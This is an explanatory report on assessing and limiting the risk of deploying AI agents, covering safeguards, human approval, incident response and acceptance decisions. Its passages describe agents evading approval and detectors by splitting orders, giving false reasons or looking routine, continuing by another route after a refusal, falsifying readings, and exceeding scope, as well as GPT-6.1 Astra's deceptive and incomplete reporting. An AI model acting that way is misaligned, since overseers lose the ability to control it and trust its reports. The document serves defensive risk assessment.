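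An average can also hide a rare, very large loss. Suppose a firm has thousands of components, R is 0.95, and the number of further failures each failed component directly causes follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts). A failure then involves 20 components on average, but more than half of all failures involve no more than two. About 4% involve more than 100, and these account for over 60% of the average. After 30 failures, the firm would still have nearly a 30% chance of never having seen one this large.

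The assessor should therefore report the range of outcomes as well as the average. For each scenario, the assessor could give the loss in a typical failure, the loss that only one failure in 20 would exceed, and the largest loss that the map allows.

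## How much risk remains after safeguards

The largest possible loss on the map will happen only if nothing stops the failure along the way. Most deployers have several safeguards that might stop it, and the assessor has to decide how much each one lowers the estimate. The assessor should count only what a safeguard does after the agent has failed. Clear instructions, for example, can make a failure less likely, but the trigger frequency already includes that effect.

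### Where each safeguard acts

A deployer can intervene at six points, from before the agent acts to after the damage:

| Safeguard | Example at the wholesaler | Against malfunction | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the connection | The agent loses its reporting tool | Prevents every failure that would use the tool | Works equally well, unless someone restores the tool at the agent's request |
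| Narrow the permission | The nightly job gets a read-only account | Prevents errors outside the permission | Works equally well there, but the agent can still misuse what is left |
| Limit the rate or size of actions | At most 30 orders a day of $2,000 each | Limits the loss from a huge or repeated order | Limits the loss per day, but the agent may stay just under the limit for weeks |
| Require approval | A manager approves large orders | Works if the error is visible in the request | Weaker, because the agent may give a false reason or split the order |
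| Detect and stop | Software flags odd orders and pauses the agent | Catches errors that look odd, but few plausible ones | Weaker, because the agent may make its actions look routine |
| Restore | Staff recover the database from a copy | Works if the copy is older than the error | Works if the agent cannot reach the copy |

The safeguards near the top depend least on why the agent failed, which also makes them easier to verify. A removed connection is unavailable to a misaligned agent as well as a confused one, and a model update does not restore it. A tester can confirm that it is gone by trying to use it from the agent's account. Detectors are harder to check because the tester has to guess what bad behaviour will look like. A detector that catches 95 of 100 planted errors might catch none of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

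Detectors also raise false alarms. If the wholesaler's software wrongly flags one order in 1,000, it will raise about 180 false alarms a year at 500 orders a day. The earlier example had two oversized orders a year. Even if the software catches both, only about 1% of its alarms are real, and staff will soon learn to dismiss them.

Removing connections also limits what the agent can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

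Limits on rate and size are a useful compromise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to stop processes on roughly 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check blocked the commands. If the check had missed them, the agent would have needed about 100 hours to reach every pod under a limit of 20 pods an hour.

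### Layers of protection analysis

*Layers of protection analysis* (LOPA), a method from the chemical industry, combines the safeguards into one estimate:

residual frequency = trigger frequency × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Each P is the probability that one safeguard fails to prevent the loss. If some triggers would do no harm even without safeguards, the assessor first multiplies by the share that would. For the wholesaler's invented stock figures, that gives the two blocked warehouses a year calculated earlier. Suppose the wholesaler has three safeguards:

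| Safeguard | Chance that it fails | Blocked warehouses per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2 |
| The software caps the size of orders | 10% | 0.2 |
| A manager approves what is left | 10% | 0.02 |
| The supplier phones to confirm unusual orders | 20% | 0.004 |

The result is one blocked warehouse every 250 years. An assessor should be suspicious of that number because it comes from three rough guesses.

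A safeguard belongs in the table only if it could prevent the loss by itself, in the time available, and without the agent's cooperation. The supplier's phone call doesn't count if it goes to a number that the agent answers.

Each probability must also be estimated from the cases that the earlier safeguards let through. The cap blocks absurdly large orders, so the manager sees only orders small enough to look plausible. A manager who would reject nine out of ten random mistakes may reject far fewer of the mistakes that get past the cap. The wholesaler should therefore test the manager with orders just below the cap.

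For misalignment, the assessor usually has no trigger frequency to start from. The assessor can still multiply the safeguards' failure rates, which here gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one oversized order in 500 getting through, and then try several trigger frequencies, as before.

A misaligned agent may reword a blocked request and try again. If misses are independent, a check that misses 10% of bad requests would let through at least one of ten reworded requests about 65% of the time. The deployer can limit this risk by suspending the agent after a few blocked requests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

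### When safeguards share a weakness

Two checks that each fail 1% of the time will both fail in one case in 10,000 if they are independent. If a fraction β of each check's failures comes from a shared cause, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about one in 900. A small amount of sharing removes most of the benefit of the second check:

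| Share of failures in common | Chance that both checks fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Adding a third check with the same weakness barely helps. With β at 10%, the chance that every check fails falls from one in 925 to about one in 1,000, whereas with three independent checks it would be one in a million. The deployer would gain more by finding the shared cause, which could be a login service, a stock feed or a person who is sometimes away.

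The same calculation applies when a second AI model checks the agent's work. Suppose the agent handles 500 orders a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and the checking model misjudges 1% of orders. If their mistakes are independent, about 18 wrong orders a year get past both. Now suppose both models come from the same family, meaning that one developer built them in similar ways, and they share a tenth of their mistakes. For example, both might read a supplier's price per case as a price per unit. About 197 wrong orders a year would then get past both.

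In that example, the checking model misses 11% of the agent's mistakes, even though it misjudges only 1% of orders overall. Testers who planted errors at random could easily overlook the difference. They should collect orders the agent actually got wrong and count how many the checking model approves.

Nobody has established a standard value of β for an agent and its checker. The earlier figure of 60% agreement between wrong models suggests that shared errors are common, but it measures something else, so it does not belong in the formula. In October 2026, US agencies advised operators to use several monitoring models, ideally from different families, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* Using several models will not help if they all read the same frozen stock feed. A plain cap on order size does not depend on the feed or on any model's judgement.

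### How closely people read approval requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not show that users approve them unread. A better test used 1,053 testers whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

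Anthropic published these results in support of its own product, an "auto mode" that replaces most approval requests with a classifier, software that sorts actions into safe and risky. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a purchasing manager would. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the testers' attention fell over a session, and the same could happen to anyone who approves requests all day.

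Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or of concerning practices did this more often than those who did not. This does not show that awareness makes people careless, since heavy users may hear about more incidents, but it gives little reason to expect training to fix the problem. The sample was not designed to represent all developers.

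Some approval requests are hard for users to judge even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

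*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information the action itself doesn't contain. A manager might approve 20 reasonable orders of $1,900 for the same item on different days without noticing that they total $38,000. Each request should show the running total.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the intended boundary. If the wholesaler's manager refuses an order, the ordering software should also block orders for the same item from other suppliers until the manager has said what was wrong.

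#### How much credit approval deserves

A quick check is to divide the reviewer's time by the number of requests. A manager who spends 20 minutes on 200 orders has six seconds for each. Reviewing only the five largest would allow four minutes for each, but the other 195 would need a different safeguard, such as the cap.

People seem to look harder at some kinds of request than others. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so this does not prove that they are good at spotting danger. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines another option, in which people write standing rules in plain language about the consequences they will allow. For example, a manager could decide once that an order may go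 ahead if staff can cancel it, and that anything else needs a signature.

Anthropic's experiment also shows that human review may add little to an automated check. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those 116, or about 5%, although they caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Using both would have reduced the share missed only from 11% to 10.4%. People might pay more attention if the classifier left them fewer requests to review, but the study did not test that.

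Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That makes sense if such changes are rare enough to study each one. The deployer can test how well the wholesaler's manager catches errors by adding a few wrong orders to the queue, blocking them from reaching suppliers, and counting how many the manager approves. If the manager did no better than the testers, the failure probability in the LOPA table would be 86% instead of 10%, and the warehouse would be blocked about once every 29 years instead of once every 250.

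### What staff can undo

Restoring a system after a failure can greatly reduce the damage, but it does not make failures rarer. Developers value the ability to recover. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

A backup needs to be out of the agent's reach, as the PocketOS deletion showed, and the deployer has to keep it long enough. If the wholesaler keeps nightly copies for 14 days and its agent writes wrong stock figures for three weeks before anyone notices, every copy will contain wrong figures. The deployer should keep some copies for longer than the assessor thinks an error could plausibly go unnoticed.

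*Delayed deletion* means a system hides deleted data before destroying it later. The delay must be longer than staff take to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before the office opens. The agent must also lack permission to shorten the delay or destroy the hidden data early.

The deployer should time a full restoration, including the work after the data is back. Suppose the last backup dates from midnight and the database fails at five in the afternoon, after 350 new orders. Restoring the backup might take six hours, and re-entering those orders by hand, at three minutes each, would take another 17.5 hours. Recording only the six hours would understate the interruption.

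Other actions cannot be undone. A bank may fail to recover a payment once the recipient has moved the money. If an agent emails a customer another customer's medical details, a second email cannot undo the disclosure. Assessors therefore cannot count restoration as reducing the risk of such losses, and the earlier safeguards have to be good enough without it.

The deployer can make some of these actions reversible for a while by holding them in a queue. The wholesaler could release payments the next morning and customer emails after an hour. A person or independent software has to check the queue during that time, or the delay only postpones the loss.

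### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in "super intelligence training and evaluation". "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, because an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to use the new term. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order did not change which technologies federal law covers.

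The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they can also apply to deployers. Frances Green, writing in the National Law Review, expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, even though they are not legal guidance.

#### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The rules can be explicit or implicit, but must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. Examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders. A *near-miss* is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

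"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The definition separates the agent's own failures from attacks, much as a deployment assessment does. But staff may not know the cause for days, so they should stop an agent that is sending money to strangers before they decide which definition applies.

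Some malfunctions also seem to fall outside the definition. If the wholesaler's agent invents a stock figure and places a bad order within its limits, it arguably hasn't broken any rule or bypassed any control. The wholesaler is still left with stock it doesn't need, so a deployer should record such losses as well.

#### Misconfigurations

Under the practices, operators should design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Some evidence beyond the incidents of 2026 supports this assumption. In a short exercise, UK AISI used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own cloud systems and found some, although methods that involved more human effort gave more conclusive results.

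Suppose one of a firm's 50 servers has a faulty access rule. A malfunctioning agent that tries to change one server at random has a 2% chance of picking that server, but a misaligned agent that tries all 50 will find it. When applying LOPA to misalignment, the assessor should therefore treat a known or likely misconfiguration as an open route, whatever share of the systems it affects.

#### Stopping the agent

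When an agent takes uninstructed actions, the practices call for automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Operators should also cancel any credentials the agent used and remove anything that would let it regain access. The Vanguard USA reports that the shutdown policies should also cover failures of the monitoring system and tampering with it. For example, a deployer could have the agent pause whenever its monitor stops responding.

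At a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST heard why AI agents can be difficult to stop. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent, because it can work through many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST plans further guidance but has set no deadlines.

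Shutting down an agent can itself cause harm if other work depends on it. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to. In slides for the NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who manages incident response for Amazon Web Services customers, advises teams to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and what they would lose by doing nothing. The wholesaler might find that its clerks can place urgent orders by hand for two days. If none of them remember how, it will be hard to shut the agent down.

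#### Restarting and recording the risk

Before a restart, the operator should rebuild the system from verified versions and confirm that the monitors, logs, network and permission limits, and shutdown mechanism work. The operator should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, so a single rerun in which the agent behaves well is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. Operators can instead feed the recorded actions to the new controls in a test copy and check whether the controls block them. This test does not require the agent to misbehave again.

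The operator then documents the decision to restart and the residual risk it has accepted. Under the same practices, the operator should also carry out a structured risk assessment before a first deployment, and deploy only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. For each scenario, a useful record would give the residual frequency, the loss, the failure probability assumed for each safeguard, and the test that supports that probability. A later reviewer could then see, for example, that the whole estimate depended on a manager reading 200 orders in 20 minutes.

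#### The people outside

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Ariel Parnes, an executive at the security firm Mitiga, criticises the guidance for leaving out the third parties that agents affect and leaving them dangerously exposed. The practices do ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But the practices are voluntary, and an organisation that does not know an agent is in its systems still has to wait for the operator to notice and tell it.

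Participants in the NIST workshop noted that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records and the means of repair. They called for contracts that cover notification, audit rights and the preservation of evidence. A deployer should settle these terms before launch. It could also prepare a short notice for each outside organisation listed in its traces, with space for the agent's account names, the times of its actions and the changes it made, so that the recipient can start repairs within the hour.

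## Deciding whether to reject the deployment

Once the assessor has a residual frequency and a loss for each scenario, someone has to decide whether the organisation will accept the risk. The decision works best as a sequence of tests. The first three check, in order, whether the deployment breaks an exclusion, a legal duty or a limit on tolerable risk. If it breaks any of these, it is rejected, however much it would earn. The last test compares the benefit with the expected loss.

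Suppose a British water company wants an agent to run its pumps and treatment plant, which would save £2 million a year. In the worst scenario, the agent lowers the dose of disinfectant to cut costs and reports normal readings. Unsafe water reaches 100,000 customers, about 100 of them die, and the total loss is £400 million. The assessor estimates that, with the safeguards in place, the chance of this is 0.3% a year.

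### Uses to exclude outright

Stix and colleagues would reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefit, and they call for written policies that describe acceptable deployments. A company can write a short list of excluded deployments before it has any project in mind. A team that has spent six months building an agent has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable, and a rule written before the project began is harder to dismiss.

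The argument against absolute exclusions is that they apply regardless of the evidence. If an agent could one day run a treatment plant more safely than people do, a permanent ban would lead to avoidable deaths. This is a good reason to keep the list of exclusions short, but it is much weaker where a single failure would do enormous, irreversible harm, because nobody could gather the evidence safely.

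A ban on "direct control" is also easy to get round. If an agent only recommends a dose, but the operator has just 30 seconds to accept or refuse it, the agent controls the dose in practice. The water company would do better to exclude an effective permission, for example "no agent may have any path to the disinfectant dose", and check the map for such a path. Under that rule, the company would reject the treatment plant proposal at this point. The remaining tests apply if the company has no such rule.

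### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

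An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products EU safety law already covers.

Article 9 may not bind a deployer that buys an agent off the shelf. But a deployer can become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use that its developer did not intend. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, so a water company in the EU that connected a general-purpose agent to its treatment plant might take on the provider's duties without realising it. A deployer must also suspend its use of a high-risk system, and inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed.

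Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, covers US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before deployment and an impact assessment. Agencies must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind private companies. An agency should confirm that no later memorandum has amended or replaced it, since US policy on AI changed several times in 2026.

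Many harmful deployments are perfectly legal. The wholesaler's agent could fill a warehouse with unwanted stock without breaching any of these rules.

### Limits on tolerable risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put numbers on tolerable risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They refer to one person's chance of death in a year:

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's view |
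|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Normally unacceptable |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Normally unacceptable |
| Between these figures and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

These guidelines have no legal force by themselves. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them.

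If 100 of 100,000 customers would die, each customer's yearly risk from the water company's agent is 0.3% × 1 in 1,000, or 3 in a million. That is within the tolerable range, so an assessor who checked only the risk to each customer would pass the deployment. But HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once, which treats an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The agent's failure would happen about once in 333 years, which is 15 times that limit.

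Most agents put money or data at risk rather than lives, so their deployers have to set their own limits. The wholesaler might decide that no agent may have more than a 1% yearly chance of costing it a month's sales. It should set this limit and the rest of the decision rule before anyone estimates the risk.

#### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk below the limit can still be too high if the company could easily reduce it. British employers have to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a miner's death, an employer can decline a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, though no fixed ratio defines "grossly".

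Suppose the water company could install a monitor, out of the agent's reach, that shuts a valve when the disinfectant falls too low. The monitor would cost £1.5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of disaster from 0.3% to 0.03%, which reduces the expected loss by £1.08 million a year. The company would reject it in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but would almost certainly have to buy it under the test of gross disproportion, because the cost is only 1.4 times the benefit. Even with the monitor, a risk of one disaster in 3,333 years would exceed HSE's guideline for accidents with many deaths.

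A cheaper measure is to exclude the treatment plant from the deployment. If the agent ran only the pumps, it would still save £1.5 million. The company would give up £500,000 a year but avoid an expected loss of £1.2 million, so cost would not be a reason to refuse this measure.

#### The test for medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, gives benefit a larger role. The manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance. If a residual risk exceeds them and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may still proceed when data and published literature show that the benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk. Otherwise it must change the device or its intended use, or abandon the project. The manufacturer also judges all the residual risks together, since risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable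 in combination.

"Benefit" in this standard means a benefit to health, so the manufacturer's profit does not count. A patient can sensibly accept a risky implant because the same patient may benefit from it. The water company's agent would fail this test because it saves money but makes nobody healthier. The standard does not apply to water companies, but they and other deployers can still consider who benefits.

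### Comparing the benefit with the expected loss

An agent that passes the limits still has to be worth having:

net benefit = yearly benefit − yearly probability of the loss × size of the loss

The *break-even probability* is the yearly probability of a disaster at which the net benefit is zero, so it equals the benefit divided by the loss. For the water company, that is £2 million ÷ £400 million = 0.5%, or one disaster in 200 years.

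Smaller failures reduce the benefit available to offset the disaster. If they cost the company £800,000 a year, £1.2 million remains and the break-even probability falls to 0.3%. The estimate of the benefit also needs evidence, and it should subtract the cost of licences, monitoring and the staff who review the agent's work. Ignoring smaller failures, the break-even probability halves if a pilot delivers £1 million instead of the £2 million the supplier promised.

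Beating the present arrangement is an easy test to pass. The agent should also beat the other ways of getting the same work done, including ordinary software and a narrower agent. Leaving aside HSE's guideline for a moment, the water company's options might look like this, with every figure measured against what happens today:

| Option | Yearly benefit | Expected yearly loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
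| Agent runs pumps and treatment | £2.0m | 0.3% of £400m = £1.2m | £0.8m |
| Agent runs pumps only | £1.5m | 0.5% of £20m = £0.1m | £1.4m |
| Ordinary scheduling software | £1.1m | 0.25% of £20m = £0.05m | £1.05m |

All three are better than doing nothing, but the full agent, which has the widest access, ranks last. To match the pumps-only agent, it would need a disaster probability of at most 0.15%, because £2 million − 0.15% × £400 million = £1.4 million. This limit is more than three times as strict as the one for breaking even with doing nothing. If the assessor compares the full agent only with doing nothing, the company could approve it even though a better option is available.

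### When nobody knows the probability

The assessor estimates a 0.3% yearly probability of a disaster, but the true figure might be 0.05% or 2%. Experience will not resolve this uncertainty, because it would take about 600 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.5%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs.

Testing the safeguards is quicker. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous change to the dose about once a year. The probability of disaster stays below 0.5% if the safeguards, taken together, miss fewer than one such change in 200. The company could insert 600 dangerous changes into a test copy of the plant. If the safeguards stopped all of them, that would support a miss rate below one in 200, provided the inserted changes were independent and resembled the ones a failing agent would make. The company would also need some evidence that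 the agent makes such a change only about once a year.

If the evidence does not show that the risk is below break-even, the case for deployment is unproven. A range of 0.01% to 0.2% passes and a range of 1% to 5% fails. A range of 0.05% to 2% is inconclusive, even if the best guess is 0.3%. When the case is unproven, the deployment should not go ahead just because nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

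How strictly to apply this standard depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A reader could object that hardly anything new would meet it, and that nobody demanded such proof from the staff or the old software. The wholesaler's capped agent can waste at most $60,000 a day, so the owner can act on a best guess and correct it later. But if a mistake could kill people or close the company, the comparison should use the top of the range.

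### Rare, extreme losses

In an expected-value calculation, a 0.5% yearly chance of losing £400 million is equivalent to a certain loss of £2 million every year. For a government that carries many such risks, the two may be nearly equivalent in practice. A company with £50 million in assets would not survive a £400 million loss, so it could not recover the money in later years. Such a company should give a fatal loss more weight than its expected cost, or set a limit that rules it out.

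Insurance, if available, can replace the rare loss with a yearly premium. An insurer that covered 200 of these agents would expect one claim a year if they failed independently. But if they all ran on the same model, a fault in it could make them all fail together, leading to £80 billion in claims. The insurer might well refuse to provide cover, or cap it far below £400 million. If a deployer cannot buy cover, that is some evidence of how an outsider with money at stake judges the risk.

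Speculative losses create the opposite problem, because anyone can argue against any project by imagining a large enough loss. For a loss of £400 billion, the water company's break-even probability would be 1 in 200,000 a year, and no test could show that an agent's risk is lower than that. As with other severe scenarios, the assessor can drop an extreme loss if the map contains no path to it and a test confirms this.

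### People who bear the risk without the benefit

A company with £50 million in assets cannot pay for £400 million of damage. If it counts only its own potential loss, its break-even probability is £2 million ÷ £50 million, or 4%. At any probability between 0.5% and 4%, deploying would benefit the company on average but cause a net loss overall. The calculation should therefore include everyone's losses.

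After a company has counted the whole loss, it still has to decide whether it may impose that loss on other people. A household can't easily switch to another water supply to avoid the risk, whereas a business customer can decline to join a pilot. People killed by a failure also can't be compensated afterwards.

However, requiring consent from everyone at risk would stop most useful activities, including lorry deliveries. Third parties may also benefit from a deployment. If the water company passed its whole saving on to its 100,000 customers, each would pay £20 a year less. The expected loss would be £12 each even if customers bore all of it, so many might accept the risk.

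They would probably prefer the pumps-only agent, which offers £15 against £1. If the company insists on the riskier version, it should be able to explain to a customer why it was necessary. If it can't get consent, it can at least put the proposal to the regulator or a customer panel, and carry enough insurance to pay for the harm that money can repair.

### Waiting, and the cost of not deploying

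Delaying the decision can be worth more than approving or rejecting the agent now if the delay produces evidence. Suppose a bank considers an agent with the same £2 million benefit and £400 million loss, but with no danger to life. The assessor thinks the yearly probability of the loss is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.5%, depending on whether the safeguards work as designed. The average is 0.8%, so approving the agent now would lose £1.2 million a year on average.

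If £500,000 of testing could establish which figure is right, the bank could deploy only in the good case, where it would gain £1.6 million a year, or £6.4 million over four years. With a 50% chance of the good case, testing first would bring in £2.7 million on average after paying for the tests, compared with nothing if the bank rejected the agent permanently.

The delay is valuable only because the tests can show whether the safeguards work. A pilot year without a disaster would provide little evidence, because it is 99.9% likely if the safeguards work and 98.5% likely if they don't. It would raise the probability that they work from 50% to just 50.4%.

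If the agent is safe, each year of delay also loses the bank most of the £2 million. The present arrangement sometimes fails as well. If the bank's staff already have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing the same loss, only the risk the agent adds to that matters, so the agent breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.6% instead of 0.5%.

Competition is a weaker reason to hurry. If a rival has an agent, the bank may lose customers by waiting, and it can count keeping them as a benefit of deployment. But competition doesn't reduce the £400 million loss, and if every bank hurries because of its rivals, they all take a risk that none of them would have chosen alone.

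### Expected value, precaution and fixed limits

A deployer could decide by expected value alone. It could follow a precautionary rule, which rejects an action that might cause severe and irreversible harm unless someone shows that it is safe. Or it could apply fixed limits like HSE's. Each rule gives a bad answer somewhere:

| Case | Expected value | Precaution | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
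| The water company's full agent | Better than nothing, worse than pumps only | Reject | Reject: disasters would be 15 times too frequent |
| The wholesaler's agent, with a $60,000 daily cap and orders that staff can cancel | Accept if it saves more than it wastes | Accept | Accept |
| Gas inspectors miss a dangerous leak every 5 years, and an agent would miss one every 20 | Accept | Reject, if the rule applies only to the new system | Reject, if the limit is one in 100 years |
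| 40 departments each add an agent with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people | Add up all 40 losses | Reject | Accept each one, although together they reach 1 in 250 |

The gas case is the most awkward for precaution and for risk limits, because applying either to the agent alone would keep the more dangerous system in use. Both need to apply to the inspectors too. If every option exceeds the limit, the company should choose the least dangerous one and keep looking for something better.

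The example of the 40 departments shows why an organisation needs to limit its total risk as well as the risk of each project. Expected value handles that case well, but it depends on a probability that may be a guess, and it doesn't account for who gets hurt. A deployer can use limits to rule out options, expected value to choose among the rest, and precaution when nobody can bound the probability of a severe, irreversible loss.

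### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Following this advice would avoid most of the dilemmas above. The agencies also recommend considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping processes that have little value. For example, the wholesaler might find that nobody reads the weekly stock summary it wanted an agent to write, and could then drop the summary.

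They are concerned partly because agents behave unpredictably, which makes it difficult to assess the security risks fully before deployment. They also point to gaps in security tools and to immature standards. The tools and standards could improve, so the case for such strict advice may weaken with time.

Many organisations have already gone further. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. Developers also encourage wider use. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gives updating customer records and filling in a tax return as examples, and promises that users can delegate with greater confidence in the model's judgement. OpenAI is selling the product, but there is a real case for wider use, because low-risk work is often low-value too, and people now do some sensitive tasks slowly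 or badly. Reid and colleagues set no such boundary and would base the decision on the organisation's readiness and the reward.

The agencies' advice is stricter if the deployer judges the risk before counting safeguards. Ordering stock, for example, is risky if the agent can buy any amount but fairly safe under a firm cap. But a deployer that judged the risk only after counting every safeguard could call almost anything low-risk.

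A workable compromise is to count removed connections, narrow permissions and hard caps, which a tester can verify from the agent's account, but not approval or detection. The wholesaler's capped agent qualifies by that measure, and the agent in the treatment plant does not. A deployer that goes beyond the advice should record its reasons, because after a failure it will have to explain the decision to its customers and perhaps to a court.

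### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting to the user.

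Rejecting the deployment of GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI commercially. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model. GPT-6.1 Astra had also fixed an earlier problem with "laziness". OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

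Here an organisation rejected a more capable system because of two specific behaviours, both of which a deployer could test for. But this was a developer's decision about a product for millions of users, so it is not a guide to what a deployer should do about one agent in one firm. Jain gave no figure for the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard next time.

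On 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. In hindsight, the refusal delayed the next Astra release by only a few weeks.

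It is less clear that the new model is safer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card, which is the safety report OpenAI published with the release. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone cannot confirm his judgement about the tests.

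OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of incomplete reporting, so the finding about omitted obstacles is awkward. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how much OpenAI improved on the shelved version. GPT-6 Astra had also set a high standard for staying within scope, at least in OpenAI's own test of difficult and impossible tasks. It never went beyond the authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards.

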